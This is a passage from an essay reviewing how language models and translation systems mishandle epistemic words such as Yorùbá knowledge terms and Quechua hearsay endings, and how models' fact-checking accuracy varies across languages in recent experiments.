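A quiz can show whether a model has learned a fact, but rarely whether it uses a word as native speakers do. Hungarian has one everyday word for an elder brother and another for a younger one, and its word for a brother of either age is rare. A widely used translation program turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a grammatically perfect Hungarian sentence that means "My elder brother is three years younger than me". The program put the word *bátyám* ("my elder brother") in the right place in the sentence but applied it to a younger brother, which the word's meaning rules out, and in that sense it lacked the concept.

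Such mistakes are more serious when the word concerns knowledge, truth or hearsay, because a system that judges claims depends on these words to work out what a person has claimed.

### Language modeling bias

Paula Helm and colleagues, who give the Hungarian example in a 2024 paper, call the general fault "language modeling bias". They use the term for technology that, by design, handles some languages less accurately than others, so that speakers must simplify or adapt what they say to fit the favoured language. They deliberately exclude shortages of text and prejudices within it.

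Multilingual word databases can lose distinctions that English does not make. Many of them link the words of hundreds of languages to about 100,000 meanings taken from WordNet, a database of English. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for raw rice and cooked rice, but English has only "rice", so the words are all linked to one another. A program that translates from Swahili to Japanese through such a database cannot tell whether a word means raw or cooked rice. Helm and colleagues also found a translation program that produced a Swahili sentence meaning, in effect, "this raw rice is tasty".

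Programs that translate between two languages by way of English lose information in the same way. The French word *cousine* means a female cousin, but the English word "cousin" doesn't show gender, so the program has to pick either *cugina* (female) or *cugino* (male) in Italian. In an example from Helm and colleagues, a female cousin who married a tall man became a male cousin in the translation.

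More data does not solve this problem while the design stays the same. A developer could add ten thousand Swahili words to the database, but each would still need an English meaning to attach to, and a word without one could not be added. Millions more French-English and English-Italian sentence pairs would improve both halves of the translation, but the English sentence in the middle would still use "cousin". *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (2024) calls English in this role a "hub language". LiveLanguage, the project that Helm and colleagues propose as an alternative, changes the design. Its database has places for meanings that English lacks, and it records where a language has no word for something.

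The argument is weaker for chatbots. A large language model has no fixed list of English meanings and reads the whole sentence, so it can use the words "three years younger" to choose the right Hungarian word for "brother". Better training can fix mistakes in that choice, and today's leading models probably avoid them. Helm and colleagues do identify a design choice that also affects language models. Developers usually split words into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, and models that work this way need more text to learn languages that build long words from many endings, such as Greenlandic and Quechua. But this design most harms languages with little text, so in practice it is hard to say how much of a chatbot's weakness comes from the design and how much from the shortage of text.

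Specialists can also get a concept wrong. The Māori word *teina* means a younger sibling of the speaker's own sex, and *tuakana* means an elder one. Helm and colleagues instead explain *teina* as an elder brother when a man is speaking and an elder sister when a woman is.

### Knowing and accepting in Yorùbá

In the 1970s the American philosopher Barry Hallen and his Nigerian colleague J. Olubi Sodipo asked Yorùbá experts how they used words for knowledge. Dictionaries translate *mọ̀* as "know" and *gbàgbọ́* as "believe". In *Knowledge, Belief, and Witchcraft* (1986), Hallen and Sodipo concluded that the Yorùbá pair does not draw the same distinction as the English pair.

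In a later essay Hallen explains the difference with a dispute about what car a friend drives. Someone who has seen the car has *ìmọ̀*, the noun from *mọ̀*. Someone who phones the friend to ask has only *ìgbàgbọ́*, because they have heard the answer rather than seen the car, even though the friend is the best possible witness. *Ìgbàgbọ́* covers everything learned from other people, including most of what schools and books teach. English speakers say they know that George Washington was the first American president, but no living person could claim *ìmọ̀* of it. On Hallen's account, a careful Yorùbá speaker accepts such information as possibly true and weighs it by the character of the person it came from, judged by how often that person's earlier statements proved right. Speakers are also expected to say how they learned what they report.

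If this is right, translating *gbàgbọ́* as "believe" and *mọ̀* as "know" misleads in both directions. Suppose a Yorùbá nurse has read the delivery note for a batch of vaccines but did not see the boxes arrive. She correctly says that she *gbàgbọ́* they came. In English this becomes "I believe the vaccines arrived", which sounds like doubt. A system that compares her statement with an official's "the vaccines arrived" may then give hers less weight because she was precise about her evidence. Translated into Yorùbá with *mọ̀*, "we know this vaccine is safe" becomes a claim to have witnessed its safety. By the same standard, a chatbot should never say *mọ̀* about the world, because it has witnessed nothing. No published experiment seems to test whether models account for this distinction.

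The evidence for the distinction is narrower than the conclusion. Kalumba (2008), in *Four Problems with Barry Hallen’s Analytic Experiments in African Philosophy*, points out that the distinction rests on about twelve *oníṣègùn*, masters of traditional medicine, from the Ekiti region. Some of their own statements do not fit it, because they use *mọ̀* for things a person does not see. They say that a person can *mọ̀* by looking inward that he is someone's enemy, and that people *mọ̀* another's character by inferring it from behaviour. Hallen also held that *òótọ́*, the word closest to "truth", always depends on someone's own experience. Kalumba replies that the quotation behind this, about a parked vehicle, shows only that seeing a thing is enough to call it *òótọ́*, not that seeing is necessary. Kalumba does not speak Yorùbá well, so these objections concern the reasoning and not the translations.

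Others object to how the research derives a philosophy from usage. Janvid (2021), in *Testimony in African epistemology revisited*, finds its view of Yorùbá testimony "unduly restrictive", and Balogun (2021), in *Rethinking the aptness of the analytic method in African philosophy*, examines whether the ordinary use of words can be the basis of a philosophy. Fayemi and Azeez, in *Epistemic Unfairness in Barry Hallen’s Account of Agency in Yoruba Moral Epistemology*, argue that Hallen's account itself treats some Yorùbá knowers unfairly. Hallen's comparison is also mismatched, because it sets the healers' considered usage beside definitions by English-speaking philosophers, whose usage is stricter and stranger than that of most English speakers. Many English speakers would say "I don't know it, I only heard it".

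### Truth in Akan

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu used Akan, the language group that includes Twi, to argue that some philosophical problems arise from a particular language and are not problems for everyone. Many philosophers writing in English have argued over the theory that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. Akan speakers can say that a statement is true by saying that it "is so", and their expression for a fact is "what is so". In Akan, the theory becomes the claim that a statement is so if it is what is so, which is too obvious to dispute.

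In *Truth and Dialogue*, Wiredu rejects the idea that truth depends on a culture's own criteria, counting it among the doctrines that make dialogue between cultures impossible. If a Twi speaker asks whether it is so that a dam has burst, the correct answer is the same as in English. A missing word can therefore matter a great deal to philosophers without affecting fact-checking. Vocabulary may not settle the philosophical question, though. *Theoretical Underpinnings of Wiredu's Empiricalism* argues that another doctrine he supported with Akan usage also depends on his general views about logic and meaning.

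### A hearsay ending dropped in translation

Some languages mark the source of information in their grammar. Cuzco Quechua, spoken in southern Peru, has three endings for this. A speaker who can see the rain says *parashanmi* ("it is raining"), one who was told about it says *parashansi*, and one who is guessing says *parashanchá*. Quechua is low-resource but not small, since Quechuan languages have about eight million speakers.

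*The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives*, by the linguist Martina Faller (2019), discusses the Quechua hearsay ending, which shortens to *-s* after a vowel. In one example, a speaker says *Paykunas qulqita saqiywan*, "They left me money (I was told)", and then adds that they did not leave her a single sol, the Peruvian currency. Quechua listeners hear no contradiction.

Suppose a mining company owes a widow compensation, and she posts the first sentence online about the company. A moderation system translates it, drops the *-s*, and gets "They left me money". It checks the company's list of payments, does not find her name, and labels the post false.

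The system correctly found that nobody left the widow any money. The error came earlier, when the translation turned her report into an assertion. She had claimed only that somebody told her about the money, which was true. Faller distinguishes the person who voices a claim from the person committed to its truth, here whoever told the widow that the company had paid. The system blamed the widow for that person's false claim. If she then says she got nothing, the English translation also makes her contradict herself.

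The widow suffers a credibility deficit, although no one in the story is prejudiced against her. Her neighbours also lose a possible warning that someone is telling people they have been paid when they have not. The case is close to hermeneutical injustice because the form she used to make herself clear never reached the system that judged her. But English can express the same meaning with "I was told", and the translation left that out.

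The case would be less clear if she had posted only the first sentence. Faller argues that people in a conversation expect one another to voice disagreement at once, so a speaker who passes on hearsay without comment usually means the listener to accept it. In one of her examples, a parent who is asked where a child is answers "in San Salvador" with the hearsay ending and intends this as the answer. Faller (2024), in *The interrogative flip with illocutionary evidentials*, still holds that the ending presents a statement without expressing the speaker's belief in it. Van Elswyk, in *Expressing belief with evidentials*, disputes her explanation of such effects and attributes them to the meaning of the endings instead of the kind of speech act. On either view, the fairest label for the post without comment would be that the payment did not happen and that the widow reported it as hearsay.

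If repeated, the error can damage a source's record. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Quechua radio station broadcasts 20 reports that someone later checks. Its reporters witnessed 12 of the events, and all 12 reports are correct. The other eight carry the hearsay ending, and three prove false. A system that ignores the endings counts 17 correct out of 20, and Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 18/22, or 0.82, that the next report is correct. For reports the station itself vouched for, the estimate is 13/14, or 0.93. A fair assessment would keep both figures, because often passing on false rumours is also a fault.

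Translating the ending as "allegedly" would be the opposite mistake. One of Faller's examples, a radio story about a robbery, has the ending in almost every clause. The speaker is telling the story as something learned from others, without casting doubt on it. Cuzco Quechua requires the ending when hearsay is a speaker's only evidence, even if the speaker is convinced.

Quechua speakers also use *-mi* for things they have not seen for themselves. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech (2025), in *From source of information to speaker commitments*, show that Cuzco speakers use it to say that there are elephants in Africa, which they learned at school or from television. In Conchucos Quechua, spoken further north, a mother used it to say that her daughter was asleep in another room, which she inferred because the girl was always asleep at that hour. Speakers can leave *-mi* out, and Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech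 think speakers add it mainly to strengthen a statement they expect others to resist. A system that gave extra weight to every sentence with *-mi* would therefore favor insistent statements over equally well-supported ones.

### Tests of hearsay marking

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models understand the Quechua endings that mark evidence. In the nearest study, *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024), Court and Elsner had four models, all now old, translate 50 Southern Quechua sentences into Spanish. With no extra help, GPT-3.5 got 45 of them completely or almost completely wrong, and GPT-4o got four that wrong. Most of the wrong translations were in fluent Spanish with no sign of error, and some added traditional medicine or maize beer that the Quechua did not mention. GPT-4o still got the person, tense or mood of the verb wrong 17 times. Court and Elsner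 did not count errors in the marking of evidence. Their own reference translation of a sentence with *-mi*, about a pretty skirt, leaves the ending out, which is normal and does no harm there. But a test scored against translations like this could not show whether a model had taken the ending into account.

Turkish provides the only direct test of this kind of grammar. Its past tense has two endings. *Gördü* means "saw", usually with the suggestion that the speaker witnessed it or is sure of it, and *görmüş* means "apparently saw" or "reportedly saw". In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences about secondhand information, such as "According to the municipality's text message, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Of the answers that used either ending, 67.7% had the more committed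 one after a trusted source, compared with 51.8% after a doubtful one. So Turkish speakers also choose the ending according to how much they trust the source.

Ten models then completed 200 such sentences in three formats. Many gave unusable answers when they had to write the missing word, and one model shifted in the right direction in one format and the wrong direction in another. When choosing between two given words, most models shifted slightly in the right direction, but no model's shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

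Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models. This holds for most of the models, but their figures show that the best ones were closer to human behaviour than the conclusion suggests. They counted a choice as correct if it paired the committed ending with a trusted source or the other ending with a doubtful one. On this measure the models scored 50–58%, apart from one that hardly answered. Scored the same way, the Turkish speakers would get about 58% (the average of 67.7% and 48.2%). In the same format, a Turkish version of Google's Gemma 2 shifted its choice of ending by 16 points depending on the source, as much as the people did. The comparison is rough, since people filled the gap freely and saw fewer sentences. All ten models were fairly small open ones, so the test is weak evidence about leading commercial systems. Turkish also has tens of millions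 of speakers and far more text than Quechua.

Models may not even have learned that a language has hearsay endings. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested models on the grammar of many languages and found that the size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text predicted accuracy better than the language's location or family. This suggests that models are least likely to have learned about hearsay endings in the languages with the least text.

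### Cultural assumptions in advice

The language of a question can also change what a model assumes about the person asking. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real chatbot conversations, and removed anything that hinted at a culture. They asked five models each question ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. All five models did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than the rest.

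They then translated every answer into English and had the judge assign it to one of six cultures: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. The judge assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the original question, although the questions were the same in every language. Some of this may be helpful, since a person who asks about savings in Hindi probably wants to hear about Indian banks. But an Arab citizen of Israel may well ask in Hebrew, and "African" covers many cultures.

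The study is limited by its 20 questions, its small or medium-sized open models, and six categories that correspond so closely to the six languages that the judge had few ways to go wrong. To check that the judge was not simply giving Hindi text lower scores, Jain and Chopra translated English answers into Hindi and Hindi answers into English, and the answers first written in English still scored higher. This partly addresses the concern, but model judges' bias towards translated-sounding text could also raise the scores of answers translated from English.

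None of the six languages is small. A model trained on little Faroese text may fill the gap with Danish or American assumptions, for instance about inheritance or childcare, but this is an untested guess.

### Explaining what a translation leaves out

One could object that any concept can be explained in another language. Hallen explains *ìmọ̀* in English, Faller conveys the hearsay ending with three words in brackets, and one sentence is enough to say what a *siida* is. On this view, translation loses only what the translator leaves out, and a model can be told to include more.

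Experiments in English give this some support. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and a conclusion, and asked how probable the conclusion was before and after one more piece of information. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but rain is less probable if there is a water festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, which included recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the probability moved 2 to 9 percentage points less when the information was hearsay. The experiment has no human benchmark, so it cannot show whether the models discount hearsay by the right amount. But most of them do respond to the words "someone said", so a translation that drops the Quechua ending loses information that the model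 would have used.

Telling a model about the grammar is less reliable. When Court and Elsner added a list of word parts and their meanings to the prompt, the weaker models translated Quechua much better, but GPT-4o did worse than with no help. Adding passages from a grammar book made little difference or made the translations worse.

Explanation also takes more space than a short summary or one-word verdict allows. A confident explanation can itself do harm. A chatbot that says "the Yorùbá hold that only seeing is knowing" presents what about twelve healers said in the 1970s as the belief of tens of millions of people, many of whom would not recognise it.

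## Experiments on judging claims in different languages

Dropping a hearsay ending in translation changes what a Quechua speaker has claimed, so a bad translation can lead to a wrong verdict. Other claims are easy to translate. "Colorado shares a border with Wyoming" means the same in Arabic, Polish and Turkish, so a system that accepts it in one language should accept it in all of them. Several experiments give models the same claims in different languages, which measures the effect of language directly because the facts stay fixed.

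### One claim in eight languages

Ahmad and colleagues tested eight publicly downloadable models on 1,500 such claims. They measured performance with AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose a model's preference for TRUE over FALSE scores 3 and 1 on two true claims, and 2 and 0 on two false ones. The true claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUROC is 0.75.

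The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | English | Average of the other seven languages | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.523 (Arabic) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.585 (Arabic) |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.762 (Chinese) |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.824 (Chinese) |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.790 (Chinese) |
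| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.862 (Chinese) |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.642 (Arabic) |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.820 (Chinese) |

The English lead averaged 0.046 but varied widely between models. It was above 0.11 in the two smallest models and only 0.006 in Qwen-32B, which did slightly better in Polish, German and Russian than in English. A large model can still do worse in another language, as DeepSeek did in Arabic. The published summary gives DeepSeek an average of 0.861 outside English, but its scores in the seven other languages average 0.830, which would raise the overall English lead to 0.050. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, it misjudged 15.7% in another language.

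Five of the eight models did worst in Chinese, including Qwen, whose Chinese developer, Alibaba, presumably trains its models on plenty of Chinese. The wording of the claims may therefore be partly to blame. The claims come from an existing multilingual test, whose makers translated fixed English sentence patterns and inserted names without adjusting the grammar. For example, the Polish version of the false claim that Croatia borders Bulgaria puts Bulgaria in the wrong case. This method favours English, as does keeping the answer words TRUE and FALSE in every language.

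The claims are also narrower than the researchers suggest. The researchers describe a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopaedic facts, but in their own breakdown all 1,500 claims come from 18 patterns of the encyclopaedic kind. Twin cities, shared borders and official languages account for 73% of the claims, and few people ask a chatbot to check a rumour about twin cities.

### Models that lean towards one verdict

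AUROC does not show whether a model favours one verdict overall. Adding 10 to every score in the example above would leave the AUROC at 0.75, although the model would now answer TRUE to everything. Ahmad and colleagues chose the measure partly because several models lean heavily towards one verdict in some languages, and they wanted to know whether the models could tell true from false at all. When they calculated plain accuracy, they set a separate cut-off for each language, an adjustment that is not made when someone asks a chatbot a question.

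Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, measured whether models lean toward answering "true" or "false" in different languages. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, and made false versions of each by replacing one of its two names. They then asked five models to label every statement true or false in eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 80% in English, but it rejected only 29% of the plausible false ones in Korean, compared with 76% in English. It called most Korean statements true, so a test of only true statements would have given it a higher score in Korean than in English.

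Qwen3-14B had the opposite fault, accepting 58% of the true statements in English and 22% in Korean. In a language that the models handled like Korean, the Llama model would probably accept both the newspaper's report about the polluted fjord and a false report about a clean one, and the Qwen model would probably reject both.

The models were also at least as good at rejecting plausible falsehoods as nonsensical ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. Park and colleagues infer that the models respond more to how familiar a combination of names looks than to whether it is true. If so, local claims are at a disadvantage, since the names of villages and local officials are unfamiliar in any combination. *SWORD* cannot test this, because it kept only facts whose names have labels in all eight languages, roughly one in 370 of the facts in the database. Llama's developers also don't officially support Korean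 or Japanese, though Mistral says its model supports both, and that model showed a similar but smaller weakness.

### Truth that does not reach the verdict

A model that misjudges a claim in Arabic may lack the fact, or it may contain the fact and fail to use it. Ahmad and colleagues looked inside the models to find out which. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as several thousand numbers. A final step, the read-out, uses the last layer's numbers to choose the next word. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these internal numbers, on 750 claims whose truth they knew, then tested it on the other 750.

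For Llama-3B in Arabic, the model's own verdicts scored 0.523 and the probe scored 0.871. The model therefore contained information that separated true claims from false ones, even though its answers were close to guessing.

Averaged over all eight models, the probe scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. That difference (0.026 before rounding) is the part of the gap between languages that comes from weaker encoding of the claims. The models' own verdicts scored below the probe by 0.066 in English and by 0.086 in the other languages. The extra shortfall of 0.021 outside English is a little under half of the English lead, and it comes from information that the models encoded but did not express. Even in English, the shortfall between the probe and the verdicts is larger than the whole gap between languages.

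However, a probe can be misleading because it picks up anything that goes with truth in the claims it has seen, such as whether the names of two towns often appear together, which is not quite the same as knowledge that they are twinned. The facts in these experiments are also well known. In the tests of Nigerian facts, models mostly lacked the answer in English as well, so a probe would probably recover much less from claims about local matters.

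### Turning internal states towards English

The researchers' remedy, called RoSh, assumes that the model arranges true and false claims in a similar shape in every language, but that outside English the shape has moved and turned, so the read-out looks at it from the wrong side. They illustrate this with invented claims, two true and two false, and a read-out that looks only at the first number of each internal state. (Their example has a third number, which is always zero.)

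| Claim | English state | Arabic state | Arabic state minus its average (5, 5) | After a quarter turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

In English, the first number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones, so the read-out separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the first number is 4 or 6 for both kinds, so the verdict is no better than chance, although the second number (7 for true, 3 for false) separates them just as well. Subtracting the Arabic average and rotating the points moves the difference between true and false claims back into the first number. The last step adds the English average, which is zero here.

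In real models the states have between 3,072 and 8,192 numbers, and a formula finds the rotation that brings 750 translated claims closest to their English originals. The researchers apply this rotation at up to three layers and leave the model's parameters unchanged. This closed 75% of the gap on average. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841, but Mistral-7B's rose only from 0.585 to 0.674 and DeepSeek's from 0.642 to 0.658. Some control experiments suggest that the method works for the reason given. When the researchers matched each claim with the wrong English one before fitting the rotation, the average score in languages other than English fell to 0.621, compared with 0.820 for the unmodified models.

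The method takes little enough work to interest a small community. Translating 750 short sentences into Faroese might take a translator a week or two, and whether the claims are true matters only for choosing the layers. Nobody has yet tried the method on a language that small, and it would do little if the model had not learned enough Faroese to encode the claims.

The test has two limits that more languages would not remove. Every claim has to exist in both English and the target language, so the test will favour facts that interest people everywhere. The claim about the salmon farm exists in only one language, so neither the measured gap nor the repair is evidence about how models judge it.

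The method also takes English as the standard. It moves each claim towards the model's representation of its English translation, so where the model is wrong in English, a perfect repair would reproduce the mistake in Northern Sámi. The researchers' consistency measure counts only claims that a model judged correctly in English, so it would miss a claim judged correctly only in Arabic. This hardly matters for claims about twin cities, but a pull towards English might do harm for customs and folk traditions, on which the leading commercial models did better in the original language. A rotation deletes nothing, so what the model has learned about the word *siida* would survive, but if the translator had written "village", the repair would align the two words.

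### Evidence in another language

Systems that search the web judge a claim against the pages they find, which may be in a different language from the claim. In *ORBIT*, Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of claim language and evidence language across nine languages. They took 2,442 English claims, each with written evidence and images, and used Google's translation service to translate the claims and written evidence into the other eight languages. A model then had to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The main model, Qwen3-VL 4B, was right 55% of the time when everything was in English. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, for the four languages with the least text. Two of them, Welsh and Māori, are small languages.

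| Language | English claim, evidence in this language | Claim in this language, English evidence | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 47.7 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Welsh | 43.2 | 46.4 | 42.5 |
| Māori | 38.7 | 42.8 | 35.4 |
| Tigrinya | 37.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 |

Trieu and colleagues conclude that the language of the evidence matters most. The table supports this, but the difference is only one to four points and may arise because evidence passages are much longer than claims. The result is still a problem for local sources, because a system could find the one Māori report that settles a question and do little better than guessing. Some of the loss may come from poor machine translation into Māori, which the researchers could not fully rule out.

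Their own repair resembles RoSh but shifts the internal states towards English without turning them. It raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on evidence in these four languages by 2.1 points on average, taking Māori from about 36% to 38%. However, when the evidence was in English or another well-resourced language, the repair made the model more likely to give a definite verdict without enough information.

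### Evidence that someone has altered

A page in the right language doesn't help if it is misleading. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) took 190 claims in each of four languages (English, German, Greek and Romanian) from a collection of European fact-checks. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checkers' own article, minus any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways, by deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most relevant to the claim, swapping in unrelated sentences, or changing key details in the most relevant sentences. Each kind of damage had a milder version, which affected 40% of the sentences concerned, and a severe one, which affected 70%.

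Changing details in the evidence reduced accuracy the most. With intact English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B reached 80% accuracy. Severe edits to details cut this to 17% and mild ones to 22%, while mild deletion of the most relevant sentences left it at 56%. In German, the severe edits cut accuracy from 71% to 24%. Shah writes that losses widen as a language's resources shrink, but here English lost more than German, 63 points compared with 46. Accuracy in Greek and Romanian had little room to fall, since it was only 25% and 18% with intact evidence.

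Fact-checkers had refuted 181 of the 190 English claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have beaten both models in the study. Shah reports scoring only the refuted claims, but the German set has 109 of them. No whole number out of 109 gives the published score of 70.53%, while 134 out of 190 does. The accuracy figures may therefore partly count how often a model answered "refuted", even when that was wrong.

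A drop in accuracy is also not always the model's fault. Shah instructed the models to base their reasoning on the documents, so a model that stops calling a false claim false after someone has edited out the contradicting details is following those instructions. Its explanation can still be a sensible reading of the falsified article, which may be why DeepSeek R1, acting as judge, lowered its rating of Llama's English explanations only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 while accuracy fell sharply. A search in a large language will often find other articles that give the original details, but a community with one newspaper has no other article to check.

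### What translating the claim recovers

Shah's four languages had different sets of claims, so comparing them mixes the effect of language with the difficulty of the claims. Translating the same claims gives a cleaner comparison. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated the Greek claims into English, Llama's accuracy with intact evidence rose from 25% to 64%, and for the Romanian claims it rose from 18% to 51%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which started higher in both languages, gained only 4 points on the Greek claims and 8 on the Romanian ones. Unless Llama answers "refuted" more readily in English, its gains show how much of its failure came from the language.

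*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that GPT-3.5 judged claims better in English translation than in the original in every language tested except Thai. But translation barely helped in the experiments by Trieu and colleagues. A small translation model raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 0.7 points on evidence in the four low-resource languages. Having Qwen3-VL translate the text itself raised it by 0.8 points and took about twenty times as long as judging the text directly. Most of the difference between the two studies probably arises because translating one sentence from Greek with a commercial model is much easier than translating a long article from Tigrinya with a small one. Translation may therefore work worst for small languages, where people need it most, and it can lose the kind of detail that the Quechua ending carries.

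### Refusals, topics and confidence

Claims that fact-checkers have investigated are messier than statements about borders. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 such claims in 30 languages and asked five models to judge them true or false, or to give no verdict. The table shows how often each model gave no verdict, and how often its verdicts were right when it gave one.

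| Model | No verdict | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% |

Out of 100 claims, GPT-4o would judge about 42 correctly and 15 wrongly and leave 43 undecided. The small Llama would judge 57 correctly and 32 wrongly and leave 10 undecided. Which model is better depends on how the reader will use the answer. A journalist who will check the claim anyway might prefer the extra verdicts, while someone who will share the answer with a village Facebook group would do less harm with GPT-4o.

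GPT-3.5, the model that Saju and colleagues examined most closely, was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims, 46% of Arabic ones and 41.9% of Polish ones, but on only 17.1% of German and 12.5% of Dutch ones. Its error rate was 37.1% on claims about the economy and the environment and 21.9% on claims about health. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of language, because each country's fact-checkers choose their own claims. For example, a Serbian organisation that checks politicians' economic figures gives a model harder claims to judge than a Dutch one that debunks miracle cures. But a statistical analysis that accounted for several such features still found that the odds of a correct verdict in Arabic were less than half those in English. The smallest languages in the set, such as Georgian and Norwegian, have several million speakers.

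All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims phrased as opinions. GPT-3.5 got 41.2% of factual claims wrong and 21.3% of opinions. Saju and colleagues suspect that models rely on tone and plausibility. Those cues would help a model spot a falsehood in a rant, but not a wrong number in a calm sentence, such as a local report of how many tonnes of waste a farm released.

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, studied the willingness to answer more closely. They sampled 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated plainly true or false, and put them to eight models the way ordinary users would, with "Is this true?" in the language of the claim. A ninth model, OpenAI's o1-preview, received only detailed instructions to act as a professional fact-checker. People sorted the free-text replies into true, false and other. Two figures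 matter here:

certainty rate = definite verdicts ÷ all claims

selective accuracy = correct definite verdicts ÷ all definite verdicts

The smallest models gave definite verdicts most often and were the least accurate when they did. On Portuguese claims, Llama-2 7B gave a definite verdict 82% of the time and GPT-4 only 27% of the time. Selective accuracy, the share of definite verdicts that were correct, was 63% for Llama and 81% for GPT-4. At those rates, Llama would give about 520 correct and 300 wrong verdicts on 1,000 claims, while GPT-4 would give about 220 correct and 50 wrong.

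Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The measurements don't fully support the comparison, because a certainty rate shows how often a model gives a definite answer, which depends on how its developers trained it to hedge as well as on how much it has learned. The practical worry is still sound, because organisations with little money use small models. Checking 1,000 claims cost less than $0.10 with Llama-2 7B, $2.22 with GPT-4o and $88.75 with o1-preview. o1-preview had 84% selective accuracy and a 72% certainty rate, so a model can be both cautious and useful.

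Selective accuracy was at most 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English. The place a claim concerned made a bigger difference. For five of the models, verdicts were 6% to 12% less accurate on claims about the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia) than on claims about richer countries. This resembles the Nigerian results, where the subject of a question lowered models' performance more than its language did. The effects of place and language overlap here, since many claims about the Global South are not in English. Larger models mostly gave verdicts on claims about the Global South less often, so people there get fewer wrong verdicts but also fewer verdicts overall.

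### What is known of the leading models

Most of these results come from models that are small, old or both, and the language effect shrinks in better ones. Trieu and colleagues write that large commercial models cope well across languages, citing the developers' own evaluations. In *SWORD*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected plausible falsehoods about as often in Korean (85–89%) as in English (87–88%), but it had also written the test sentences, which Park and colleagues think helped it. Commercial chatbots still did worst in Hindi in the test on BBC news stories.

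When leading models do give verdicts, they often differ. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that five frontier models gave differing verdicts on 63% of 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz's fact-checking platform. A person who asks only one chatbot would not see this disagreement. The models rated each claim on a five-point scale, so some verdicts may have differed by only one point. Lenz also sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in the result.

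It is also unclear which languages these models can work in. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) asked models to list the languages they support. Across several wordings of the question, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named 18. The lists changed with the wording, and all of them shrank once the researchers checked the sentences the models wrote in each language. In long writing tasks in 141 languages, all the models did well in high-resource languages but were much less reliable at even replying in low-resource ones when asked to.

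A smaller specialised model may be a better choice for some of this work. Shcharbakova (2025), in *When Scale Meets Diversity*, found that on detailed verdicts in 25 languages, a small model trained for the task far outscored general models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which made poor use of the evidence and favoured the most common labels. Amatya and Setty (2026), in *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, describe a working system at Factiverse that uses one compact model to spot claims, another to rank evidence and a third to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. But such models need training examples, and a single part-time fact-checker working in a language produces very few.

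Asking a chatbot how sure it is does not solve the problem either. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) put medical questions to five large recent models and asked for their confidence. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one. On a relatively easy set of questions, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.869. On specialist questions, the five models scored between 0.41 and 0.61, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 0.41, tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Medicine is a different subject from local news, but the models in the test of regional customs were overconfident in the same way. Stated confidence seems to be least informative on subjects a model has learned little about, which for most models include the affairs of a Faroese village.

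## Experiments on rating local sources

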